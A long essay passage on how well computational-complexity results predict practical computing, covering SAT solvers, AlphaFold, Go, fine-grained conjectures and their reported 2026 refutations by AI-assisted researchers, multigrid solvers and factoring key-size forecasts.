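Exponential growth does show up in Koch and colleagues' data. Only 14 instances took the old solvers more than two hours but less than 24, so twelve times as much computing solved few additional instances, as the bottom row of the earlier table on compute budgets would suggest. The growth rate was a decent guide to what more hardware would do for a fixed algorithm, but a poor guide to what people would be able to solve in 2020, because the algorithms changed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites both solver studies as precedents, and adds that some areas of computing improve rapidly while others stagnate.

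### What makes real instances easy

Nobody has a full explanation of why SAT solvers do so well on industrial formulas. One partial explanation is "backdoors", small sets of variables that, once they have values, make the rest of a formula easy to solve. *Scale-Free Random SAT Instances* (2017) describes findings that industrial formulas often contain them. If a formula with a million variables has a backdoor of 20, a solver that knows the backdoor needs to check only 2^20 (about a million) easy cases instead of 2^1,000,000 assignments.

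Another candidate explanation is community structure. The variables of an industrial formula tend to fall into clusters, like the modules of a chip, with few clauses linking different clusters. Clustering correlates with running time, but *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) shows that it can't fully explain the solvers' speed, because random formulas with strong clusters still require exponentially long proofs from standard solvers. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) reports that clusters within clusters predict running time better. The evidence for both kinds of structure is correlational, and researchers found it after the solvers already worked.

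The same solvers perform poorly when the structure is missing. To make a random 3-SAT formula, a program picks three variables at random for each clause and negates each with probability one half. Formulas with few clauses per variable are easy because they have many solutions, and those with many clauses per variable are easy because contradictions appear quickly. The work peaks near 4.26 clauses per variable, where formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) shows this peak even at 75 variables.

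Schwardt and Budich (2025), in *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints*, worked with satisfiable random formulas at this density. One with 1,000 variables appeared to be out of reach for Kissat, the winner of all the main tracks of the 2024 SAT competition. Their solver, which guesses an assignment and repairs it step by step, solved that formula and many larger ones, up to 15,000 variables. The chance that one run succeeds still fits an exponential, falling as (1 + b)^(−N) for N variables, where b is about 0.0003 for their solver and 0.002 for WalkSAT, the older method they built on. Both solvers therefore scale exponentially, but at 15,000 variables the chance of success per run is about 1% for the new solver and one in ten trillion for WalkSAT. A repair method can't show that a formula has no solution, so it can't be used to prove that a chip has no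 fault.

Small instances can be hard too. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) ran five solvers on a 160-variable formula that encodes a known fact about coloring the numbers 1 to 160, and none finished within 60 seconds. They also used a search program to evolve hard formulas, guided only by the solver's running time. Their three-solver portfolio typically solved random 200-variable formulas in 0.01 seconds, but it took 12 seconds on the hardest evolved formula.

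However, an instance bred to be hard for some solvers may be easy for others, and a fourth solver finished that formula in 0.63 seconds. Difficulty also depends on the solver for the classic pigeonhole formula, which asserts that 12 pigeons fit into 11 holes with no two sharing. The standard solver MiniSat had not finished it when it reached the 60-second limit, but a solver that first looks for symmetries refuted it in 9 milliseconds. Theoretical advances do not yet help with the general case in practice. AI systems found subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT in October 2026, but Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that one of them beats existing methods on general formulas only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

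Ordinary business problems are sometimes too hard to solve exactly as well. Jeremy Kun, who built integer programs at Google to plan data centers, described one case in Halfspace's *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023). The team wanted to use one huge model, but the best solvers couldn't handle it in about 12 hours. Kun partly blames numerical problems, since the costs ranged from single memory sticks to the power use of whole data centers. But Kun also says that the exponential growth appears in the last 0.01% of optimality, because proving that no better plan exists becomes close to brute force. The team split the model into pieces and gave up on the global optimum.

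### Protein folding and AlphaFold

That compromise is the usual way around premise 4, the assumption that only an exact answer is acceptable. Protein structure prediction is a larger example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and for decades biologists wanted to compute the shape from the sequence. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, yet real proteins fold in seconds or less.

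Theorists modeled protein folding as a search for the shape with the lowest energy. In the simplest version, each amino acid either repels water or doesn't, the chain lies on a grid, and the best fold has the most contacts between water-repelling units that aren't next to each other in the chain. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a cubic grid is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid. The difficulty also appears in practice. A 2022 paper by Koch and colleagues lists five integer programs from a 2003 library that still had no proven optimum, and one of them, protfold, is a protein folding problem.

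In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes in a blind competition with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to laboratory methods. For a typical protein, AlphaFold 2 takes minutes on one graphics processor. Someone who had used the 1998 proofs to forecast progress would not have expected this result.

AlphaFold's success doesn't contradict the hardness proofs. AlphaFold is a neural network trained on the roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and it predicts a structure without searching for the lowest energy. It also uses related proteins in other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch. The proofs cover every possible sequence, including artificial ones that encode a packing puzzle. A protein that folds unreliably is mostly useless to a cell, so the sequences that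 occur in nature are a selected and unusually easy subset (premise 3). A prediction that is off by the width of an atom is also good enough for most biologists (premise 4).

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. It is weaker on proteins with few known relatives, it usually returns one shape for proteins that switch between several, and it doesn't reliably predict how a single mutation changes stability. When DeepMind applied it to the human proteins in 2021, it made confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids. Many of the others probably belong to stretches that have no fixed shape. None of these limitations follows from NP-hardness. Some come from the training data and some from the way DeepMind posed the task.

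### Go

The hardness result for the board game Go is stronger, since it doesn't depend on the P versus NP question. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that, under one common version of the rules, deciding who wins from a given position on an n×n board is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. This problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm. On the standard 19×19 board, with about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, there are around 10³⁶⁰ lines of play.

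After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people often cited the size of Go's game tree as the reason Go would remain hard for computers. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go player, told The New York Times that year that it might take a hundred years or even longer. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and then Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Hut's estimate was too long by at least 80 years, and Coulom's by about eight.

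Robson's theorem should have had little effect on either forecast. It describes how the computation needed for perfect play grows with the size of the board, and people play on a board of fixed size. The tree argument does concern the 19×19 board, but it gives the computation needed to examine the whole tree, which no strong human player does. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest a few promising moves and another to estimate who was ahead, so it could skip nearly all of the tree. It examined thousands of times fewer positions per move than Deep Blue had in chess. The better argument for pessimism in 1997 was that nobody could write a program that judged a Go position well. That was true at the time, and it was a fact about existing software that did not depend on a growth rate.

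Beating Lee Sedol also required only better play than his, not perfect play. The forecasters' instincts have held up for exact solutions, since researchers have completely solved Go only on tiny boards such as 5×5. Strong programs can also still play terribly in rare positions, and an opponent can deliberately find those positions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to exploit KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could easily beat it.

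### When an approximate answer is also hard

Some problems are also hard to approximate. If every clause in a 3-SAT formula has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even for formulas where some assignment satisfies every clause. In a network of n people, it is NP-hard to guarantee finding a group of mutual acquaintances whose size is within a factor of n^0.99 of the largest. With a million people, that factor is about 870,000.

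Assuming that P and NP differ, these theorems rule out efficient algorithms that guarantee a close approximation on every input. They leave premise 3 open because an algorithm can be useful without such a guarantee. A program could satisfy 99.9% of the clauses in its users' formulas and fail on contrived ones without contradicting Håstad's proof.

Other tasks have no useful approximation. A chip designer who asks whether any input triggers a fault needs a yes or no answer, and a cryptanalyst gains little from a secret key with 1% of its digits wrong. For tasks like these, premise 4 is true, so the forecast depends on the other premises.

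### Features that predicted an escape

According to Roughgarden, the running time of the standard algorithms in an undergraduate course does not vary much between inputs of the same size. A sorting program has to read the whole list, and a good one does little more than that, so every input takes close to the worst-case time. Schoolbook multiplication of two full matrices takes the same number of steps whatever the numbers are. Where running time does vary a lot, as with the simplex method and SAT, the worst-case bound carries little information about ordinary use. A forecaster can easily check how much a program's running time varies by timing it on a few hundred real inputs.

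Worst-case arguments also deserve much more weight when someone benefits from finding hard inputs. Cryptographers deliberately choose hard inputs, and so do opponents like the one that beat KataGo. But engineers who write scheduling problems aren't trying to defeat the solver, and evolution favored protein chains that fold.

AlphaFold and AlphaGo both learned from large collections of solved examples, AlphaFold from known protein structures and AlphaGo from records of expert games. The availability of such examples is a weaker predictor of success than these two cases suggest, because AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go without any human games. It could generate its own examples because the rules of Go determine who won. Protein structure prediction had no such substitute for laboratory work.

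The most useful sign in advance was probably that some process already found good enough answers quickly on the inputs that occur in practice. Cells fold proteins in seconds. Human professionals play Go well while considering a tiny part of the game tree. The simplex method had been fast for two decades when Klee and Minty published their example. This evidence was public before each surprise, but it didn't show when a computer would do the same.

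These cases are famous because the outcome was a surprise, so we can't use them to estimate how often hardness results mislead. No fast process of any kind was known for large random formulas at the satisfiability threshold, and although solvers have improved, their running time there still appears to grow exponentially.

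## Lower bounds that rest on unproved conjectures

Researchers expect solving random formulas at the satisfiability threshold to take exponential time, mainly because nobody has found a faster method. But premise 1 of an asymptotic argument requires a lower bound that holds for every algorithm.

Theorists can rarely prove large lower bounds on running time. They usually try to do so through Boolean circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit with about T log T gates can imitate any program that takes T steps on a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, so a proof that a problem needs enormous circuits would show that it also needs an enormous running time. But according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), nobody has shown that any problem in NP (the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly) needs more gates than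 some constant times the length of its input. Robson's theorem about Go and OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication are limited exceptions. Go on boards of unlimited size is complex enough to encode every exponential-time computation, and the matrix bound counts arithmetic operations on numbers, not bits.

In place of proofs, theorists use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a method for turning any input for A into inputs for B, so that a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A. Fine-grained complexity is the branch of theory that tracks exact exponents in these reductions. Suppose nobody has solved A in less than n² time for decades, and A reduces to B with almost no loss of efficiency. Then an n^1.9 algorithm for B would also beat the best known algorithm for A, which helps explain why people have failed to speed up B. In this way, a few conjectures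 about problems like A support lower bounds for hundreds of others.

### Five conjectures and how they connect

- **3SUM.** Given n numbers, do three of them add up to zero? The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, walks inward from both ends of the list looking for two others that cancel it, which takes about n² steps. The conjecture is that no algorithm takes n^(2−ε) steps for any constant ε above 0.
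- **All-pairs shortest paths (APSP).** Given n towns and the lengths of the roads between them, find the shortest distance between every two towns. The textbook method tries every town as a stopover for every pair, which takes about n³ steps. The conjecture is that no algorithm takes n^(3−ε).
- **The exponential time hypothesis (ETH).** There is some constant c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps.
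- **The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH).** In k-SAT, each clause has up to k parts. For every ε above 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. In other words, as clauses get longer, trying all 2ⁿ assignments becomes nearly the best method.
- **The orthogonal vectors conjecture (OV).** Given n lists of zeros and ones, are there two that never have a 1 in the same position? Checking all pairs takes about n² steps, and the conjecture is that no algorithm takes n^(2−ε), even when each list has only some constant times log n entries.

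SETH implies both ETH and OV. The reduction to OV splits a formula's N variables into two halves, each with 2^(N/2) possible assignments. Each half-assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the half-assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. A vector from one half and a vector from the other have no 1 in the same position exactly when the two half-assignments together satisfy every clause.

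*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) gives a small example with variables x₁ and x₂ in one half and y₁ and y₂ in the other. The clauses are "x₁ or y₁", "not x₁ or y₂" and "x₂ or not y₁". Each half's assignment becomes a vector with a 1 for every clause it leaves unsatisfied. If x₁ is false and x₂ is true, the vector is (1, 0, 0). If y₁ is true and y₂ is false, it is (0, 1, 1). No position has a 1 in both vectors, so the two assignments together satisfy the formula. With N variables, there are n = 2^(N/2) vectors on each side, so an algorithm for OV that took n^1.9 steps would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which SETH rules out.

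A fast OV algorithm would refute SETH, but a fast SAT algorithm wouldn't necessarily give a fast OV algorithm, because nobody knows how to turn an arbitrary list of vectors into a suitable formula.

3SUM and APSP belong to a separate family. Both reduce to Exact Triangle, the problem of deciding whether a network with a number on each link contains a triangle whose numbers add up to zero. Exact Triangle in turn reduces to a problem about finding triangles in networks with few links. Nobody knows a reduction from SAT or OV to any of these problems.

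### 3SUM and shortest paths

All of these conjectures except OV were refuted in October 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the first two with algorithms that solve 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and APSP in n^2.9995.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to look into open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to verify and improve constructions that are secure only if a relative of Exact Triangle is hard. The model instead found an algorithm that breaks this assumption, first for typical inputs and then for all of them. It produced 16 million tokens of output during the session, with no human input. Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement. They simplified it, strengthened it and worked out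 what else followed. After they finished writing, another internal Anthropic model checked the main theorems in Lean.

The algorithm works on the problem at the end of the chain of reductions. Given two groups of N sets, all drawn from a small collection of D items, the problem is to find the size of the overlap for N²/√D chosen pairs, each with one set from each group. Computing each overlap separately takes about N²√D steps. Computing all N² overlaps at once with fast matrix multiplication takes slightly more than N² steps. Most theorists thought no algorithm could do much better than N².

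The new algorithm runs a recursive matrix multiplication method from 1982 but skips every branch that contributes only to unwanted pairs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this with other recursive methods, without success. It works here because the 1982 method uses an algebraic identity by Arnold Schönhage in which many of the wanted answers share intermediate products. The running time is N²/D^0.063, so the saving now grows with the size of the problem.

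To get from there to 3SUM and APSP, Alman and Vassilevska Williams used existing reductions from those problems to triangle finding. Theorists had built the reductions to show that triangle finding was hard, but they also turn a faster algorithm for triangle finding into faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. Each reduction loses some of the speedup, which is why the final exponents are so close to 2 and 3. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* appeared by the end of the month, and Chukhin lists several more papers with simpler proofs or faster algorithms.

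*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) added a further case in November. In a network of n people whose links each join three people, the task is to find four people such that every three of them share a link. Theorists had conjectured that no algorithm beats trying all groups of four, which takes about n⁴ steps, but Fischer's algorithm takes n^3.99999. Fischer got the algorithm from a long chat with ChatGPT, had Claude refine it, and describes the human input as minimal.

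The table shows how useful these results would be to a programmer. The fourth column makes the very generous assumption that the new algorithm has no overhead. The last column assumes that each step of the new algorithm takes twice as long as a step of the textbook method.

| Problem | Textbook cost | New cost | Saving at n = 1 million, no overhead | Crossover size, overhead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
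| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 1.1% | 2^1,250, or about 10^376 |
| APSP | n³ | n^2.9995 | 0.7% | 2^2,000, or about 10^602 |
| Four-person hyperclique | n⁴ | n^3.99999 | 0.01% | 2^100,000, or about 10^30,103 |

An overhead of 2 is far too low, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the actual constants "enormous". They also expect better exponents. For example, the reduction from APSP keeps only a third of the available saving, and they point to a way to keep all of it. Keeping all of it would move the APSP crossover in the table to about 10^172 towns.

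### Satisfiability

OpenAI announced on 26 October that an algorithm solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is a quantity that eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n. This refutes ETH and therefore SETH. Anthropic published an independent proof the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of this proof on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

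*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. Five of the eight assignments to A, B and C satisfy both "A or B" and "B or C". Counting them would be easier if the clauses had no variable in common, because one could count each clause separately and multiply. The example therefore replaces B in the second clause with the mixture (1−t)·B + t·C, where t is a number that can vary. Each clause scores 1 if true and 0 if false, and mixtures can give scores in between. Multiplying the two clauses' scores for each assignment and adding up the eight products gives 5 − 2t.

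At t = 0 the mixture is B, so the sum is the count we want, but the clauses share a variable. At t = 1 the second clause becomes "C or C", and the clauses share no variables. The first has three satisfying assignments and the second has one, so the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so the straight line reaches 5 at t = 0, which is the count. The full algorithm does the same with a more complicated curve, using a few values of t at which a large formula nearly separates into small groups. Calculating the slopes takes the most computation, because they involve the shared variables.

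Anthropic's algorithm instead rewrites the count as a sum of many smaller counts, some with a minus sign. It does each one in whichever order takes the least computation, and repeats the process on the smaller counts.

The evidence for the result is now about as strong as it can be. Anthropic's proof is in Lean, and so is OpenAI's proof of a slightly weaker bound. Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity mentions two shorter proofs that other theorists produced within days, and reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed ETH in 1999, will study OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams. By 28 November, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, could cite an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT heavily but credit the main ideas to themselves.

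The running time in OpenAI's theorem is 2^(c·n·log log n/√(log n)), for an unstated constant c. If c is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent at a million variables is about 0.97n, barely below the n required to try all assignments. Dias and Lima point out that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, which would make it 0.71n. The best earlier algorithms for 3-SAT already take only about 2^(0.39n) steps. With natural logarithms and c equal to 1, the new exponent doesn't drop below 0.39n until there are about 10^79 variables, roughly a tenth of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

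The constant is not 1, either. Dias and Lima calculate that the theorem guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only beyond 10^32 variables if the constant is 2, 10^126 if it is 3, and 10^3,517 if it is 10. They also trace the constants through OpenAI's proof and find that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, it guarantees no gain over trying every assignment until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

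Anthropic's algorithm has smaller constants but is equally unusable. According to its paper, the bound beats trying all assignments only when the logarithm of the number of clauses exceeds 8,000, so the number of clauses has at least 2,400 digits. For formulas with one clause per variable, Majdoddin puts the crossover for the published algorithm at 2^33,858 (about 10^10,192) variables. For 3-SAT in general, the crossover is about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables.

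Majdoddin brought the one-clause-per-variable figure down to about 2^420, which suggests that ordinary tinkering can lower such figures a lot. But he also proved that, counting only the main term of the cost, no algorithm with the same basic structure can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, however good its constants are, so a practical version would need a new idea.

### What the refutations left standing

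Thousands of pages of theory depend on these conjectures, but refuting one would not by itself show that the lower bounds resting on it are false. A result of the form "if ETH is true, then problem B is hard" implies nothing about B if ETH is false. Whether the refutation implies a faster algorithm for B depends on the direction of the reductions between B and 3-SAT.

Some problems did become easier. Many are equivalent to APSP, with reductions in both directions, so the speedup applied to all of them. One example is tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare RNA structures. Other problems have a reduction in only one direction. Deciding whether three of n points lie on a line is at least as hard as 3SUM, and theorists took this as the explanation for why nobody could do it in less than n² time. That explanation no longer holds, but there is still no faster algorithm for the problem.

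The new satisfiability results gave subexponential algorithms for some problems, such as finding a large group of people who are all strangers to one another, but not for others. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of the latter, mostly problems in which the chosen points have to form a connected network. A formula that describes connectedness needs about n log n variables for n points, and at that size the new algorithms give no speedup. Fortnow similarly explains that translating the traveling salesman problem or subset sum (deciding whether some subset of n numbers adds up to a target) into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best algorithms for subset sum still take about 2^(n/2) steps.

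The OV conjecture also survived, and the lower bounds on attention depend on it and on SETH. As of November, Chukhin had found no way to derive a faster OV algorithm from the new results, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams exclude OV from the list of problems their method speeds up. One reason is that the SAT algorithms apply only when clauses have a fixed maximum length, while the reduction from SAT to OV also works for clauses of any length. For formulas with clauses of any length, it is still unknown whether any algorithm beats 2ⁿ by a constant factor in the exponent.

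Theorists quickly looked for new foundations. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that, for any constant ε above 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because the exponent in their running time, n·log log n/√(log n), eventually exceeds n^0.99 or any other power of n below 1. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), which gives another route to refuting ETH, also from late November, doesn't contradict it either.

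Brunner and colleagues proved that most ETH-based lower bounds also hold, in slightly weaker form, under the older hypothesis. For example, ETH implies that finding a round trip that visits every vertex of a planar graph with n vertices once takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c > 0. The older hypothesis implies that no algorithm can do it in 2^(n^(0.5−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0.

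That repair is good for theorists but of very little use to a forecaster, because the Satisfiability Hypothesis allows algorithms that would be extremely fast in practice. For example, it is consistent with an algorithm that takes 2^(n/(log n)⁴) steps, which is about 80 steps for a million variables, plus the time to read the formula. ETH had the same weakness when nearly everyone believed it. The constant c could have been 0.00001, in which case a formula with a million variables could have taken only about a thousand steps. Neither hypothesis ever set a minimum number of steps for an input of any particular size.

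Zhou rebuilt the quadratic lower bounds differently, starting from an assumption about one special family of formulas. The clauses in these formulas get longer as the number of variables grows, so the new algorithms don't apply. Under this assumption, OV needs about n² steps when the vectors have somewhat more entries than usual, and so does edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The derivation looks straightforward, but the assumption is doubtful because it dates from 2026 and hardly anyone has tried to break it yet.

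Some theorists try to avoid conjectures by proving lower bounds for restricted kinds of algorithm. Chukhin proved that trying all pairs is nearly the best possible for OV among circuits with a fixed number of layers. The theorem needs no unproved assumptions, but 3SUM had similar support. Any 3SUM method that uses the numbers only to check whether weighted sums of three of them are positive, negative or zero needs n² steps. The new algorithm avoids this bound by scrambling the numbers modulo a prime. For the hyperclique problem, theorists had proved that a broad class of algebraic methods needs n⁴ steps. Fischer's algorithm falls outside that class because it handles different parts of the sum in different orders.

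Chukhin's theorem is about circuits with a fixed number of layers. Small circuits of this kind can't tell whether a long row of bits contains an odd number of ones, so they are bad at algebra. All of the autumn's refutations used algebraic algorithms, which the theorem therefore doesn't cover.

### How much an old conjecture is worth

Two years before these results, Bill Gasarch wrote a note explaining why he believed the conjectures, which he later published unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons for believing the 3SUM conjecture were that many people had tried and failed to refute it, and that he thought it was true. He wished for a stronger argument, like the one for P ≠ NP, where a fast algorithm for one problem would make thousands of unrelated problems easy. He has now been right about one of four conjectures, the Unique Games Conjecture,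 which turned out to be true.

Decades of failure to settle a conjecture show that it is hard for the people who tried, but they show much less about what a new kind of researcher will find. In October 2026 a model did in one session what specialists had not done since the 1990s, so a conjecture's age counts for less than it did in 2025. One in four is probably too harsh a base rate, though, because Gasarch's four conjectures are all ones that AI systems settled, and we don't know how many others the same systems tried and failed to settle.

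3SUM and APSP had also looked easier than OV for years, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams list the warning signs. 3SUM takes about n·(log n)² steps if one counts only comparisons between sums. Given a proof of the answer, whether yes or no, a computer can check it in about n^1.5 steps. Nobody has found similar results for OV or for satisfiability with clauses of any length. But nobody had found either sign for 3-SAT before ETH fell, so their absence is only mildly reassuring.

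A refutation matters to an AI forecast only if it changes how much computation some task takes by the forecast date. So far none has, because the algorithms behind the refutations are galactic, meaning they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. A prediction of computing time based on the 3SUM conjecture's exponent of 2 would have been just as good with an exponent of 1.9992. Fischer treats such hypotheses as markers of where current knowledge ends, which is reasonable for the next few years of practical computing.

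Gasarch suggests retreating to the conjecture that 3SUM needs n^1.5, "at least until AI gives an O(n^1.499999) algorithm". A later algorithm with an exponent anywhere near 1.5 could be useful at ordinary input sizes if its constants were modest, and the Fourier transform result in November shows that a large improvement can arrive in one step. It is therefore a mistake to treat OV as certain. A probability of about 70% that it remains unrefuted through 2027 seems defensible, but 95% seems too high. The chance that somebody is running a faster exact algorithm for OV on real data by then is much smaller, perhaps 2%, because that would require a refutation, a much lower exponent and small constants, all within about a year.

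## Cases where growth rates predicted practice

Growth rates have been useful for forecasting in several fields, despite the surprises in satisfiability, Go and protein folding. People have used them for decades to estimate how much computation a task would take, and the estimates were good enough to plan with. Physical simulation has one of the longest records of such estimates.

### Poisson's equation

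Poisson's equation relates a quantity that varies through space, such as an electric potential, to its sources. To solve it on a computer, engineers lay a grid over a cube, with n points along each edge. The equation ties the value at each point to the values at its six neighbors, so the computer has to solve n³ equations for n³ unknowns.

In the 1940s people could solve these equations with banded elimination, an organized version of the school method of solving for one unknown and substituting it into the other equations. This takes about MK² multiplications, where M is the number of equations and K is how far apart in the list two linked unknowns can be (Rice, 1976, *Algorithmic Progress in Solving Partial Differential Equations*). On the cube, M is n³ and K is n², because neighbors in the third direction are a whole layer apart, so the total is about n⁷.

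*Petaflop/s, seriously* (Keyes, 2007) lists the main methods that followed. The last two columns below come from the growth rates alone, using base-2 logarithms.

| Method | Year | Operations | At n = 64 | Gain over 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banded elimination | 1947 | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion | |
| Optimal over-relaxation | 1950 | n⁴ log n | 100 million | 44,000 |
| Conjugate gradients | 1971 | n^3.5 log n | 13 million | 350,000 |
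| Full multigrid | 1984 | n³ | 262,000 | 16.8 million |

The 1950 and 1971 methods start from a guess and improve it in repeated sweeps, correcting each point's value using its neighbors. Information moves only one grid cell per sweep, so an error that stretches across the whole cube takes many sweeps to remove.

Multigrid avoids this by using coarser grids. A few sweeps remove the jagged part of the error, and what remains is smooth enough to represent on a grid with half as many points per side. A sweep on that grid takes an eighth of the work and carries information twice as far. The program repeats this down to a tiny grid and then works back up. The sweeps on all the grids together take 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …, or about 1.14, times the work of those on the finest grid. Since any method has to write down n³ values, no method can have a lower growth rate than multigrid. The textbook *Applied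 Numerical Linear Algebra* describes the constant factor as "modest".

At n = 64 the algorithms gained a factor of 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, which Keyes translates as a reduction from six months to one second. These improvements took about 36 years, and if computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they also became 2²⁴, or 16.8 million, times faster. The two gains are equal only at n = 64. At n = 32 the algorithms would have gained a factor of about a million, and at n = 128 about 268 million.

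Constant factors could not change this forecast because the exponents are so far apart. By the crossover formula given earlier, even if each multigrid step took 1,000 times as long as an elimination step, multigrid would be faster from n = 6 upward. For Strassen's matrix multiplication, where the exponents differ by 0.19 instead of 4, an overhead factor of 10 was enough to push the crossover past n = 100,000.

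Rice checked the same history with the constants included, by counting multiplications on grids that give an error of 0.1%. With 30 points per side, elimination takes 22 billion multiplications, or 2.5 days on a typical large computer of 1975. Over-relaxation takes 8.5 million, or 85 seconds. Rice's counts therefore give a speedup of about 2,600. Comparing only the powers n⁷ and n⁴ gives 27,000, which is about ten times too high but still favors the right method.

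Growth rates missed another large gain completely. A method from 1964 takes 2n⁴ multiplications, or 1.6 million at n = 30. Combined with a more accurate approximation of the equation, it needs only 8 points per side for the same error, and the count drops to 8,200. That is a factor of 200 with no change in the growth rate. (Rice marked this count as theoretical, since nobody had tested it in practice.)

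Keyes also used growth rates to make a forecast. Suppose a simulation has a physics part whose work is proportional to the number of grid points, N, and a solver whose work grows as N^1.5. Engineers usually enlarge the grid when they get a bigger machine. If the solver takes half the running time on 64 processors, it will take 97% on 65,536, even if the program uses every processor perfectly. Keyes thought that most research groups' machines were still too small for them to have seen this effect. The forecast is persuasive because it starts from a share of running time that programmers can measure.

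### Factoring records

RSA, an encryption method that websites have used for decades, is secure only if nobody can find the two primes whose product is a public number N. The fastest published method for factoring such numbers is the number field sieve, which grew out of an idea John Pollard had in 1988. It looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N. For example, 10² − 3² = 91, so 91 = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For a large N, the program first collects a huge number of values that split into small primes, a stage called sieving. It then solves a very large system of equations to find which of these values multiply together to give squares.

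The expected running time is proportional to

exp((1.9229 + o(1)) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero as N grows. This increases faster than any power of the number of digits, but more slowly than an exponential. The formula comes from a heuristic argument about one method, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. It's an upper bound that people use as if it were a lower bound, on the bet that no better method will turn up.

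Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, used the running-time formula for the number field sieve to recommend key lengths for every year to 2050. They did not trust its absolute values. Without the o(1) term, the formula gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for the 155-digit (512-bit) number factored in 1999, but the actual work was less than 3 × 10¹⁷. The relative error changes slowly with N, however, so the ratio of two values is much more reliable than either one. If factoring one number took time t, factoring a somewhat larger number takes about t multiplied by the ratio of the larger number's formula value to the smaller's.

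They therefore started from the computing work measured for the 1999 factorization, less than 10,000 MIPS years. (A MIPS year is a year's work by a DEC VAX 11/780, a 1970s computer. An ordinary PC in 1999 did about 450 times as much.) They assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, that attackers' budgets would double every ten years, and that better algorithms would halve the work every 18 months. Keys had to be as hard to break in the target year as DES, an older encryption standard, was in 1982. This gave a minimum key length of 1,881 bits for 2020. Starting instead from the factoring records of 1988 or 1994 made little difference to the recommendations.

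For small increases in the number of digits, the formula was right to within a factor of about two. Going from 130 digits to 140 should have taken four times the work but took about twice the work, largely because of a better way to set up the sieve. Going from 140 to 155 should have taken seven times the work but took four times.

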